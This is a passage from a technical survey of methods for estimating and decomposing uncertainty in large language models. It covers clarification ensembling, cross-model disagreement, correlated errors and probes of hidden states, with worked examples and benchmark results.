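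Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a formula in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. Their method splits total uncertainty into a part caused by input ambiguity and a remainder. It needs only the model's text output, so it also works when a model's weights are not public.

### How clarification ensembling works

First, a clarification model writes several versions of the question, each fixing one reading. This can be the model under test or a different one. If the question is already clear, it should leave the question as it is. The model under test then answers each version several times, and a language model sorts the answers into semantic clusters. This gives one distribution over answers for each version, and the method averages these distributions. Then

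H(average distribution) = disagreement between versions + average entropy within a version

The disagreement between answers to different clarified versions of a question is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of clarification. Hou and colleagues treat this as aleatoric uncertainty, and the average entropy of the answers within each version as epistemic uncertainty.

This reverses the interpretation of the usual ensemble formula, in which disagreement is the epistemic part of the uncertainty. The arithmetic is the same, but here the question varies instead of the model, so disagreement should reflect differences between the versions of the question.

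Suppose a model generates ten answers for each *Jungle Book* film. For the 1967 film, eight are Holloway and two are Sebastian Cabot, who voiced the panther. For the 2016 film, all ten are Johansson.

| Version of the question | Holloway | Cabot | Johansson | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 film | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2016 film | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average distribution | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.94 |

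The total uncertainty is 0.94 nats. The average entropy within a version is (0.50 + 0) / 2 = 0.25, and the remaining 0.69 comes from disagreement between versions. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about which film the user means, and the rest comes from the model's uncertain knowledge of the 1967 cast.

If the user had specified the 1967 film, the clarified versions would have differed only in wording. If the model then split its answers evenly between Holloway and Cabot for every version, the total uncertainty would be 0.69 nats, and all of it would count as epistemic because the split would be the same for every version.

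The remainder measures missing knowledge only if input ambiguity is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty. Hou and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that their interpretation departs from the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty. The assumption fails for the question about type 2 diabetes drugs, where rewording the question doesn't change the spread of right answers, so the method counts the whole spread as epistemic. The method therefore separates input ambiguity from all other sources of uncertainty combined. Like semantic entropy, it also misses confident errors.

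### Tests on unclear questions and wrong answers

Hou and colleagues tested whether the disagreement term was higher for ambiguous questions than for clear ones. They used GPT-3.5-turbo to answer 200 questions from AmbigQA, a set of real Google queries that people had labelled as ambiguous or clear. With clarifications written by GPT-4, the disagreement term separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.717. Semantic entropy reached 0.549, and asking the model how likely the question was to be ambiguous reached 0.550. These scores don't measure how well each method separates wrong answers from right ones.

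They also imitated an ordinary ensemble by varying the example questions in the prompt instead of training several models. The aleatoric term had an AUROC of 0.536 and averaged 0.13 for both ambiguous and clear questions. An ensemble of separately trained models might still work, but training several large models was too expensive.

A second dataset, AmbigInst, contains ambiguous instructions, such as asking to sort the objects in a table without specifying which property to sort by. The AUROC was 0.813 for the disagreement term and 0.660 for semantic entropy. The dataset has 364 inputs but only 25 different instructions, 15 of them ambiguous, so it covers a narrow range of cases.

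Hou and colleagues used total uncertainty to predict which answers were wrong, on 200 questions from each of two other datasets. On Natural Questions, also drawn from Google queries, the AUROC was 0.723, compared with 0.638 for semantic entropy and 0.704 for asking the model how confident it was. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was 0.897, compared with 0.882 for semantic entropy. Some of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The clarification model only rephrased the questions in this test, so the results provide little evidence about resolving ambiguity. The researchers did not test the epistemic term alone.

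### What the method depends on

The results depend heavily on the quality of the clarifications. When Hou and colleagues replaced GPT-4's clarifications with the ones people had written for AmbigQA, the AUROC rose from 0.717 to 0.898. On AmbigInst, the reference clarifications raised it from 0.813 to 0.967. A working system would not have these reference clarifications, but the gap suggests that finding the possible readings of a question is the main difficulty. When a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters generated the clarifications, the AUROC on AmbigQA was 0.671, so a small model can do this task, though less well than GPT-4.

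Bad clarifications can also create disagreement even when the original question is unambiguous. "Who has the highest number of likes on Instagram?" has one answer at any given time. If the clarification model adds "in 2015" to one version and "in 2017" to another, the answers will differ because the question has changed.

The model must also be calibrated once the question is clear, as Hou and colleagues point out. If a model puts 0.95 on one answer to a clarified question and 0.05 on another, when both are equally likely to be right, the entropy for that question is 0.20 nats instead of the 0.69 that an even split would give. The epistemic term would then greatly understate the model's lack of knowledge.

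Refusals cause a similar problem. If the model always declines to answer one clarified version of the question, the method treats that clarification as invalid and drops it. This makes sense when the clarification model has invented a nonsensical reading. But the model may also decline because it doesn't know the answer, and then the method discards evidence of missing knowledge.

Missing knowledge can hide ambiguity. A model that knows only the 2016 *Jungle Book* might name Johansson for both films, and the question would look clear because both versions of it got the same answer. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish the ambiguity of a question from the ambiguity a particular model can resolve. They count a question as ambiguous for a model only if the model can reliably give at least two of the right answers when told which reading to use.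 They tested four existing ambiguity scores by this standard, including the one from clarification ensembling, on models up to GPT-5.5, and most of the scores performed close to chance.

In the paper's own method, the model lists possible answers, writes a clearer version of the question to fit each one, and answers each version ten times. An answer stays on the list if the model gives it at least six of those ten times. The system abstains if no answers remain, gives the answer if one remains, and asks the user what they meant if several remain. This method performed best overall, but it also keeps false answers that the model repeats consistently.

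### Graded similarity between answers

Clarification ensembling puts answers into clusters, so two answers count as either the same or entirely different. This works poorly for answers that differ only in degree, such as descriptions of a temperature as "extremely high", "somewhat high" and "moderate". Spectral Uncertainty, which Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, keeps the two stages of sampling but replaces the clusters with degrees of similarity.

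A separate model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The method uses these embeddings to compute a similarity between every pair of answers, where 1 means identical and values near 0 mean very different. It puts the similarities in a matrix and divides by the number of answers. The eigenvalues of this matrix are non-negative and add up to 1, so their entropy can be calculated as if they were probabilities. The result is called the von Neumann entropy, a measure from quantum physics.

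For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Identical answers give eigenvalues of 1 and 0, with an entropy of 0. Completely different answers give 0.5 and 0.5, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. A similarity of 0.8 gives 0.9 and 0.1, with an entropy of 0.33. Clustering could give only 0 or 0.69.

The total uncertainty is the entropy of all the answers together. The epistemic part is the average entropy within each clarified version of the question, and the aleatoric part is the rest. Graded similarity may sometimes be a drawback for factual questions, because the answers "1931" and "1932" could have similar embeddings even though at most one is right.

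Walha and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the clarifications and tested Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and LLaMA 4 Maverick. The table gives the AUROC for telling ambiguous questions from clear ones.

| Dataset and model | Semantic entropy | Clarification ensembling | Spectral Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Phi-4 | 0.533 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| AmbigQA, LLaMA 4 | 0.461 | 0.595 | 0.604 |
| AmbigInst, Phi-4 | 0.606 | 0.717 | 0.864 |
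| AmbigInst, LLaMA 4 | 0.559 | 0.697 | 0.860 |

Graded similarity helped a lot on the artificial instructions, but the gain for LLaMA 4 on real questions was negligible. A score that used graded similarity without clarifications reached 0.759 on AmbigInst with Phi-4, better than clarification ensembling. It reached only 0.484 on AmbigQA, so the clarification step seems necessary for real questions.

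The same holds for error detection. With LLaMA 4 on trivia questions, total uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.716 when measured by semantic entropy, 0.828 by clarification ensembling and 0.848 by Spectral Uncertainty. On Natural Questions, the last two were almost equal, at 0.749 and 0.750. The two clarification methods' advantage over semantic entropy may come partly from extra samples, since they used ten answers per clarified version of a question, or up to 100 in all, while semantic entropy used ten per question.

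### Medical questions

Walha's group tested only the aleatoric and total terms, so neither they nor Hou's group established whether the entropy within a clarified version indicates errors. *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (Ziletti and D'Ambrosi, 2026) provides some evidence from systems that translate questions about patient records into database queries. For example, the question "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?" could refer to age at diagnosis or current age, and each reading gives a different count.

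Their method also compares answers by degree of similarity. It separates ambiguity between readings, which calls for a question to the user, from instability within a reading, which calls for a human check of the query. Before applying the method to patient data, they tested it on 300 AmbigQA questions with five models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used human-written readings and counted an answer as right only if it fitted the reading that had produced it.

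Instability within a reading predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.627, compared with 0.550 for the overall spread of answers. For Claude, neither score was much better than chance. Among questions whose answers varied a lot overall, accuracy was 57% when the answers were fairly stable within each reading and 21% when they were not. This supports the idea that variation within a clear reading is a worse sign than variation between readings.

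People asking about their own health leave out even more. Someone who asks "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" may not mention a pregnancy or a kidney problem. *Mind the Ambiguity* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite medical exam questions to be vague. One original describes a 23-year-old woman, 22 weeks pregnant, with burning urination, and lists her temperature, blood pressure and examination findings. The vague version says that a pregnant woman feels pain while urinating and asks how best to help her. Two people checked 200 rewrites, and each judged 96% of them to be truly ambiguous.

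Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations after it had processed the question, instead of generating clarifications. For four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the classifier distinguished vague questions from clear ones with an AUROC between 0.887 and 0.9999, while semantic entropy scored between 0.445 and 0.619. The classifier also added little delay. A response took about 1.2 seconds, compared with 10 to 26 seconds for semantic entropy.

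These figures probably overstate how well the classifier recognizes ambiguity. The vague questions are also shorter and use everyday words instead of clinical ones, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognize GPT-4o's rewriting style. A fairer test would include clear questions that are also short and use everyday words.

The researchers then simulated a conversation by replacing each flagged question with its original version. Accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points on average. This shows that the missing details matter, but every question in the test was vague, so the test did not penalize asking too often. Real patients would also rarely reply with a complete set of examination findings.

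### Whether ambiguity is irreducible

Hou and colleagues call uncertainty from input ambiguity irreducible because it remains however well the model learns. But the user can remove it by answering a clarifying question, as in the example of the unnamed country's capital. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, therefore argue that the usual division between reducible and irreducible uncertainty no longer holds for systems that can ask questions.

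Kirchhof and colleagues give the example "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", where the answer depends on the country. No model can determine the date from what the user has typed so far, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the system could reduce it by asking which country the user means, and epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the reducible kind. Kirchhof and colleagues draw on an argument that Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen made about engineering in 2009. On this view, the label depends on what the designer intends to reduce, so the uncertainty is epistemic while the system is still asking questions and becomes aleatoric when it stops.

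Asking users for clarification doesn't always work, because they may not know the missing detail or may lose patience with too many questions. Current training may also not encourage models to ask. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 575 ambiguous questions. When asked directly, most models recognized more than half of the questions as ambiguous, but they also labelled many clear questions ambiguous. When given the questions to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most did so only about 5% of the time. Newer models may behave differently.

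It is therefore wrong to call input ambiguity "irreducible" when a system can ask for clarification, even if it rarely does. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are still useful as shorthand, including for deciding which data to train a model on. They ask researchers who use the terms to define them and to say what each estimate is for.

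## Disagreement between different models

Clarifying a question can show why a model's answers vary. But when a model is confidently wrong, its answers hardly vary, so semantic entropy and clarification ensembling both miss the error. A different model may not make the same mistake. If one model always gives 1931 as the opening year of the Sydney Harbour Bridge and several others give 1932, the disagreement is a reason to check the first model's answer.

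*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a score. The score needs only the text of the models' answers, so it also works for models available only through a company's interface.

### How the score works

The method samples answers from the model under test (the target) and from a few comparable models. An embedding model then measures how similar the answers are in meaning. This gives two averages: self-similarity, between the target's own answers, and cross-similarity, between the target's answers and those of the other models. Then

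within-model uncertainty = 1 − self-similarity

epistemic uncertainty = self-similarity − cross-similarity

total uncertainty = within-model + epistemic = 1 − cross-similarity

The epistemic term is calculated by subtracting one similarity from another. If a target model's answers vary, they would differ from other models' answers even if those models behaved exactly as the target does. The subtraction removes that part of the difference.

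Suppose two answers have a similarity of 1 if they give the same year and 0.2 if they do not. The bridge opened in 1932.

| Target's answers | Other models' answers | Within-model | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 1932 | always 1932 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| always 1931 | always 1932 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| always 1932 | always 1931 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| half 1932, half 1931 | always 1932 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
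| always 1931 | always 1931 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score catches the confident error in the second row, but it gives the same 0.8 to a target that is right when the other models are wrong. It misses the error in the last row, which all the models share. In the fourth row, the target is uncertain about the year, but its epistemic uncertainty is zero. Hamidieh and colleagues call the within-model term aleatoric, although here it comes from gaps in the target's knowledge rather than from the question.

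Self-similarity cancels out of the sum, so total uncertainty depends only on how far the target's answers are from the other models' answers.

### Tests on ten tasks

The main tests used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Each served as the target on 100 prompts from each of ten tasks, which included trivia, mathematics, translation and summarization. Total uncertainty was computed from two answers per model, and the within-model score from ten answers by the target, to keep the comparison fair. An LLM judge marked the answers. The table gives the AUROC on six of the tasks, averaged over the five targets.

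| Task | Within-model | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine several facts | 0.582 | 0.654 | 0.733 |
| Conversational questions about a passage | 0.659 | 0.774 | 0.800 |
| German–English translation | 0.742 | 0.704 | 0.867 |
| Trivia | 0.774 | 0.600 | 0.817 |
| School mathematics | 0.617 | 0.529 | 0.651 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.533 | 0.541 | 0.557 |

On average, total uncertainty beat the within-model score on all ten tasks. The gains on passage questions and translation are less certain because the models got 91% to 97% of these right, so each model made only three to nine errors. The questions that combine several facts are better evidence, since the models got 29% to 42% of them wrong.

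The researchers also compared total uncertainty with 15 other scores on eight of the tasks, using Mistral as the target. Total uncertainty had an average AUROC of 0.718, compared with 0.639 for the best of the other scores and 0.584 for semantic entropy. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, total uncertainty raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

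The epistemic term was often weak by itself. It helped most when the target model's answers were consistent, which is the case the method was designed for. Among the 5% of answers with the least within-model variation, wrong answers had significantly higher epistemic uncertainty than right ones. Sampling other models helped more than taking extra samples from the target. On trivia questions, going from 5 to 20 samples raised Mistral's within-model AUROC only from 0.71 to 0.76, while total uncertainty, computed from a single answer from each of the five models, had an AUROC of 0.87.

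Adding other models can also make the score worse. In mathematics, where Llama was the most accurate of the five models with 69% right, its AUROC fell from 0.727 to 0.626. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that disagreement with less reliable models makes the score worse for a strong target, as in the third row of the bridge example.

### Choosing the other models

Hamidieh and colleagues required that the ensemble cover a range of plausible answers, that its members not be near-copies of each other, and that more reliable models count for more. They met these requirements by picking models of similar size from different companies and weighting them equally. In MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh says the team tried many other, more complex approaches, but this simple one worked best.

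One alternative was to make the ensemble from copies of the target with random noise added to their weights. This sometimes improved on the within-model score, but by less. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) provide a possible reason in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They trained small models that shared the early part of their training and then continued separately. Their fitted curve implies that models that share the first half of training disagree about 63% less than models trained entirely separately.

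A few models gave most of the benefit, with the largest gains usually between two and three models, counting the target. On the trivia test, loading five models one after another on a single processor took 392 seconds, while using a separate processor for each model took about 78 seconds. Ten samples from one model took 244 seconds.

### Ensemble semantic entropy for code

Wrong programs are a good test of the same idea, because a computer can check whether two programs behave alike. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, run each generated program on a set of test inputs and put programs with identical outputs into one semantic cluster. They average the cluster distributions of several models and take the entropy of the result, which they call ensemble semantic entropy. It splits exactly:

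ensemble semantic entropy = average entropy within a model + Jensen–Shannon divergence between models

The Jensen–Shannon divergence equals the mutual information in the standard ensemble formula. Suppose one model writes six programs that all behave one way, and a second writes six that all behave another way. Each model has an entropy of 0, but their average distribution, (0.5, 0.5), has an entropy of 0.69 nats, all of it from the divergence. If the task has a single correct behaviour, at least one model must be wrong, but the score does not show which.

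Wei and colleagues first checked how often a model repeats its own mistake. They had GLM4-9B and Qwen3-8B write six programs each for easy programming-contest problems, then looked at problems where at least three of the programs were wrong. At least five of the six programs had the same wrong behaviour on 31% of these problems for GLM and 49% for Qwen. When each model supplied three of the six programs, this fell to 6%, and on those problems both models made the same mistake.

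The entropy should be high when few of the programs are correct, so the closer its correlation with correctness is to −1, the better. Pairing gpt-oss-20B with Qwen3-Coder-30B changed the correlation from gpt-oss-20B's −0.60 to −0.71, which was better than either model alone. Pairing Qwen3-8B with GLM changed it from Qwen3-8B's −0.67 to −0.74, but GLM alone had already reached −0.74. Pairs from the same family gained less or nothing.

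The gains were larger when the system had to decide which programs to accept. With the threshold set to accept 5% of failing programs, the system accepted 72% of passing programs when Qwen3-8B was paired with its partner, compared with 40% when it used Qwen3-8B's own semantic entropy. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the share rose from 18% to 49%. Some of this gain may not come from the score, because mixing the samples also changed which program the system chose.

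Wei and colleagues also used the score to save computation. Two smaller models tried each problem first, and a model with 480 billion parameters took over when too few programs passed the public tests or the programs disagreed too much. This system solved 86.1% of the problems, compared with 87.7% for the large model with repeated sampling and debugging, and used 64.9% less computation. With only one small model in the first stage, it solved 81.8%, because it accepted more wrong programs early.

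### Errors that models share

Neither method can detect an error that all the models make. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that similar training data could make epistemic uncertainty too low. They point to a comparison across tasks of how far the models' correct answers overlapped and how well the epistemic term found errors. The two were correlated at 0.72, so the term tended to work better where the models got the same questions right. Their explanation is that on such tasks the models agree when they are right and usually give different answers when they are wrong.

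This test is inconclusive because it measures overlap in correct answers and does not identify the questions on which every model gave the same wrong answer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counted the errors that 71 models shared on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, while random choice would give 33%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

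*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found the same pattern in newer models. On 14 of 46 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, and on 10 of those they chose the same wrong option. Chance would produce about 5 matches, given how often each model chose each letter. Both models usually repeated these answers across samples, so these were confident errors. The numbers are small, and a few of the questions may have faulty reference answers.

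Multiple-choice tests probably overstate how often models agree on a wrong answer to open questions, where there are many more ways to be wrong. Larger panels also help. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of models unanimously gave an answer counted as wrong on 6 of 198 science questions. Four of these were genuine errors, and each came from a shared convention or rule of thumb, such as reporting the enthalpy of formation, a measure of heat, per mole.

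Choosing models from different companies may not reduce shared errors by much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that shows why. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both accept it) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises this to 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 only reduces it to 8.2%.

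These correlations are close to what Gorbett and colleagues measured. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of 15 open models to judge whether claims were true. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families (8.9% versus 9.8%). With another type, that share was slightly higher for different families (8.9% versus 8.4%). Making the models more accurate would help more than making them more different. Hamidieh and colleagues found that models from different companies worked best, but they compared them with noisy copies of one model, not with other models from the same company, so the two results are compatible.

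### Whether disagreement measures ignorance

The formula for epistemic uncertainty starts from the distance between the target model and an ideal model whose answers follow the true distribution. No such model is available, so Hamidieh and colleagues use the other models instead, assuming that their average distribution equals the true one. In practice, the score measures how far the target is from the other models. It would also measure how far the target is from the truth if the assumption held, but the assumption clearly fails on the mathematics problems, where the five models got only 35% to 69% right.

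Ravanbakhsh and colleagues make the difference precise for next-token predictions. They combine the models' predictions into one and show that

average KL divergence of the models from the truth = disagreement + KL divergence of the combined prediction from the truth

Suppose the first of two possible answers is right, and two models assign the pair probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Their divergences from the truth are 0.105 and 2.303, an average of 1.204. The combined prediction is (0.5, 0.5), with a divergence of 0.693. The difference of 0.511 is due to disagreement between the models and makes up 42% of their average divergence.

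Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call disagreement between models the visible part of epistemic uncertainty. The rest, which includes errors that all the models share, is invisible. They estimate that the visible share grows as models get larger, because the invisible part shrinks faster. How quickly it grows depends on their estimate of the loss that even a perfect model would have. Their result covers only single tokens. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models share more wrong answers, which suggests that whole answers may behave differently.

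Models can also disagree when none of them lacks knowledge. If the target always recommends metformin for type 2 diabetes and the others always recommend a sulfonylurea, epistemic uncertainty is high although every answer is defensible. Hamidieh and colleagues state this limit and find that the epistemic term ranks errors poorly in news summarization, where many different summaries are acceptable. Wei and colleagues avoid the problem by using only tasks with one correct behaviour. (A later section covers a proof that ensemble disagreement can mislead when several answers are right.)

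The format of a test can cause models to disagree. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, as might be expected if the questions required the same missing knowledge. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern followed the letter of the correct option. When Ali reordered the options, the pattern stayed with the letter rather than the question. It came mostly from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose "A" in 81% of its replies.

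Disagreement can still help find errors even when it doesn't measure ignorance. If two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, and the second model may contain knowledge that the target lacks. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, run the target's answer through a second model and measure how improbable the words are under that model. On multiple-choice questions covering many subjects, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the target's own token entropy. The second model did not need to be more accurate than the target for this to work. On trivia questions with a supporting passage, the target's own probabilities sometimes predicted correctness better.

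## Reading epistemic uncertainty from a model's internal state

Sampling ten answers or running several models multiplies the computation needed for each question. Looking inside the model during the single run that produces the answer takes less. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, usually several thousand, for each token, called the token's hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a large matrix to get a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

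Different hidden states can produce the same output probabilities, so the hidden state may contain signs of missing knowledge that the output does not show. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (Bakman, Kang et al., 2025) applies this idea to questions about a supplied document, where models usually err by failing to find or use what the document says rather than by failing to remember a fact. The paper therefore defines epistemic uncertainty broadly, as a lack of the knowledge or ability needed to answer correctly and reliably.

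### From the true distribution to hidden features

For each token, the derivation starts from the cross-entropy between the true distribution p* and the model's prediction p, and keeps only the epistemic part, the KL divergence. Since p* is unknown, the method needs a substitute for it.

The substitute is the same model with the best possible prompt, the added text that brings its predictions closest to the true distribution on average. This prompt changes the model's hidden states but not its weights. Nobody can find it in practice because there are too many possible texts to search. The substitution is more plausible for questions about a document, where the input already contains the facts, than for trivia, where one general prompt could hardly supply every fact the model never learned.

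Let h be the real model's last hidden state, h* the ideal model's, and W the matrix that turns hidden states into scores. With the ideal model's prediction standing in for p*, Bakman and colleagues prove that

KL(p* ‖ p) ≤ 2 ‖W‖ ‖h* − h‖

Here ‖h* − h‖ is the distance between the two hidden states, and ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a distance. The proof assumes that both models have the same W. Since ‖W‖ is the same for every question, only the distance affects how answers are ranked.

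A small distance guarantees a small divergence, but the divergence can also be small when the distance is large. Suppose there are only two tokens and the hidden state is their two scores. If the real model's state h is (0, 0), it predicts probabilities of (0.5, 0.5). An ideal state of (2.2, 0) gives (0.9, 0.1), with a divergence of 0.37 and a bound of 4.4. An ideal state of (2.2, 2.2) gives the same (0.5, 0.5) as the real model, so the divergence is 0, but the bound is 6.2. Ranking questions by distance would therefore put these two cases in the wrong order.

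The last step splits the distance into parts that people can interpret. Many researchers believe that models represent features such as toxicity approximately as directions in the space of hidden states. Both hidden states are then sums of the same feature vectors vᵢ, with amounts αᵢ in the real model and βᵢ in the ideal one:

h* − h = Σ (βᵢ − αᵢ) vᵢ

Each difference βᵢ − αᵢ is a feature gap. A model may have a huge number of features, so Bakman's group keep only the three they expect to matter most: whether the model relies on the document, whether it understands the document, and whether it answers honestly. They chose these by reasoning about likely failures rather than by measuring which gaps are largest.

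### How the method finds the features

To find each feature, the researchers run the model's own answers through it twice, with prompts that differ only in that feature.

| Feature | One prompt | The contrasting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Context reliance | Use only the document | Ignore the document and use your own knowledge |
| Context comprehension | The document with the correct answer added | The document alone |
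| Honesty | Be honest | Tell a lie |

For each question, the method takes the difference between the two hidden states. It then uses principal component analysis to find the main direction in these differences, which becomes the feature vector. To measure how strongly a new answer shows the feature, the method averages the hidden states over the answer's tokens and takes the dot product with the feature vector. The main tests used 256 questions with labelled answers to find the vectors, choose the best layer for each feature and fit three weights. After that, scoring an answer takes only three dot products and no extra runs of the model.

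The formula also requires βᵢ, the amount of each feature in the ideal model, which nobody can measure. Bakman and colleagues set βᵢ = wᵢαᵢ and choose the weights wᵢ that best predict whether answers are right. The gap becomes (wᵢ − 1)αᵢ, which is just a rescaling of αᵢ, the amount measured in the real model. A model that did not rely on the document at all (α = 0) would therefore have no gap in context reliance, even though an ideal model would rely on it. In practice, the score is a trained predictor of errors with three inputs, and the theory mainly guides the choice of those inputs.

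### Results on supplied documents

The tests used 1,000 questions about scientific papers, 1,000 about Wikipedia passages and 1,000 about stories, and an LLM judge marked the answers. The table gives the PRR of feature gaps, of the best of five sampling methods in each row, and of SAPLMA, an older classifier trained on hidden states with the same number of labels. The sampling methods, which include semantic entropy, used five answers per question.

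| Model and documents | Feature gaps | Best sampling method | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, papers | 0.649 | 0.539 | 0.599 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wikipedia | 0.666 | 0.535 | 0.530 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, stories | 0.597 | 0.597 | 0.473 |
| Mistral 7B, papers | 0.597 | 0.549 | 0.444 |
| Mistral 7B, Wikipedia | 0.542 | 0.458 | 0.532 |
| Mistral 7B, stories | 0.385 | 0.555 | 0.538 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, papers | 0.585 | 0.451 | 0.591 |
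| Qwen2.5 7B, Wikipedia | 0.626 | 0.365 | 0.579 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, stories | 0.510 | 0.485 | 0.451 |

Feature gaps beat the best sampling method in seven of the nine rows. Their average PRR was 0.57, compared with 0.46 for semantic entropy. But the sampling methods use no labels, so the fairer comparison is with SAPLMA, which averaged 0.53.

Bakman's group attribute the poor result for Mistral on stories to length, since 13% of the stories exceeded the model's 32,000-token limit. Length is probably not the whole explanation, because SAPLMA also uses Mistral's hidden states and reached 0.538 on the same stories.

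The choice of directions clearly matters, since three random directions had an average PRR of only 0.17. The best feature varied. Comprehension alone reached 0.668 for Llama on Wikipedia passages, slightly better than all three features together. Context reliance alone scored −0.169 for Llama on stories, which is worse than dropping answers at random. The main benefit of combining the features is that it protects against picking a bad one.

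The average PRR was 0.55 with 128 labels. With 64 labels it was 0.49, about the same as SAR, the strongest sampling method on average. To test performance on questions unlike the training data, the researchers trained on one set of documents and tested on another, and feature gaps held up better than SAPLMA. All three sets consist of questions about supplied text, so the results provide little evidence of how the method would transfer to other tasks.

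### Predicting semantic entropy from one answer

An earlier method avoids the need for labelled answers. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each training question, computed their semantic entropy, and divided the questions into high- and low-entropy groups. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict a question's group from the model's hidden state for a single answer. The probe needs no extra samples for a new question. It also works on the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, with only slightly worse results.

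These probes found errors about as well as probes trained on correctness labels when tested on the kinds of questions they were trained on. On new kinds of questions, their average AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher, depending on the model and answer length. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a model's uncertainty is easier to read from its hidden states than correctness, which depends on facts outside the model. Semantic entropy computed from ten samples was still more accurate than the probes. Because the probes are trained to imitate semantic entropy, they should also miss confident errors.

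Probes can also learn shortcuts. On a set of biomedical questions, the probes for Llama 2 7B predicted semantic entropy very well even from early layers. The researchers think this is because many of the questions had yes-or-no answers, which vary little, so the probes could predict entropy just by detecting the type of question.

### Disagreement between experts

In mixture-of-experts models, another internal signal is disagreement between experts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few for each token. Gemma 4 26B, for example, has 128 experts per layer and uses eight per token, plus one that is always active. If the active experts produce very different outputs, this might indicate missing knowledge, as disagreement does in an ensemble.

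Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, combined expert similarity with other measures of routing, hidden states and attention. They trained a classifier on answers labelled by an LLM judge. Averaged over five sets of questions, its AUROC was 0.912 for Gemma 4 and 0.882 for OLMoE, a smaller model. HaluNet, an existing detector that does not use the experts, reached 0.901 and 0.851. Although the new detector needs only one run, it made generation take about three times as long. Sampling five answers took even longer.

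Expert similarity alone did much worse. Its AUROC was 0.717 for Gemma 4 but 0.397 for OLMoE, so its relationship with errors reversed between the two models. Experts are also trained together, and their outputs may differ because they do different jobs rather than each attempting the whole task as a complete model. Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical link between disagreement inside a model and distance from the truth does not hold for language models. They base their epistemic interpretation on results from image models.

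### Divergence in attention

At each step, every attention head in a model assigns the earlier tokens weights that add up to 1. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) measures how far these weights are from uniform using KL divergence, which for T tokens equals ln T minus the entropy of the weights. A head that attends equally to four tokens scores 0, and one that attends to only one of the four scores ln 4, or about 1.39. The method averages each head's score over the answer and trains a classifier that keeps only the most useful heads.

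On questions that combine several facts, the AUROC for Mistral 7B was 0.78, compared with 0.70 for semantic entropy. The semantic entropy figure comes from another group's experiments, so differences in setup may explain part of the gap.

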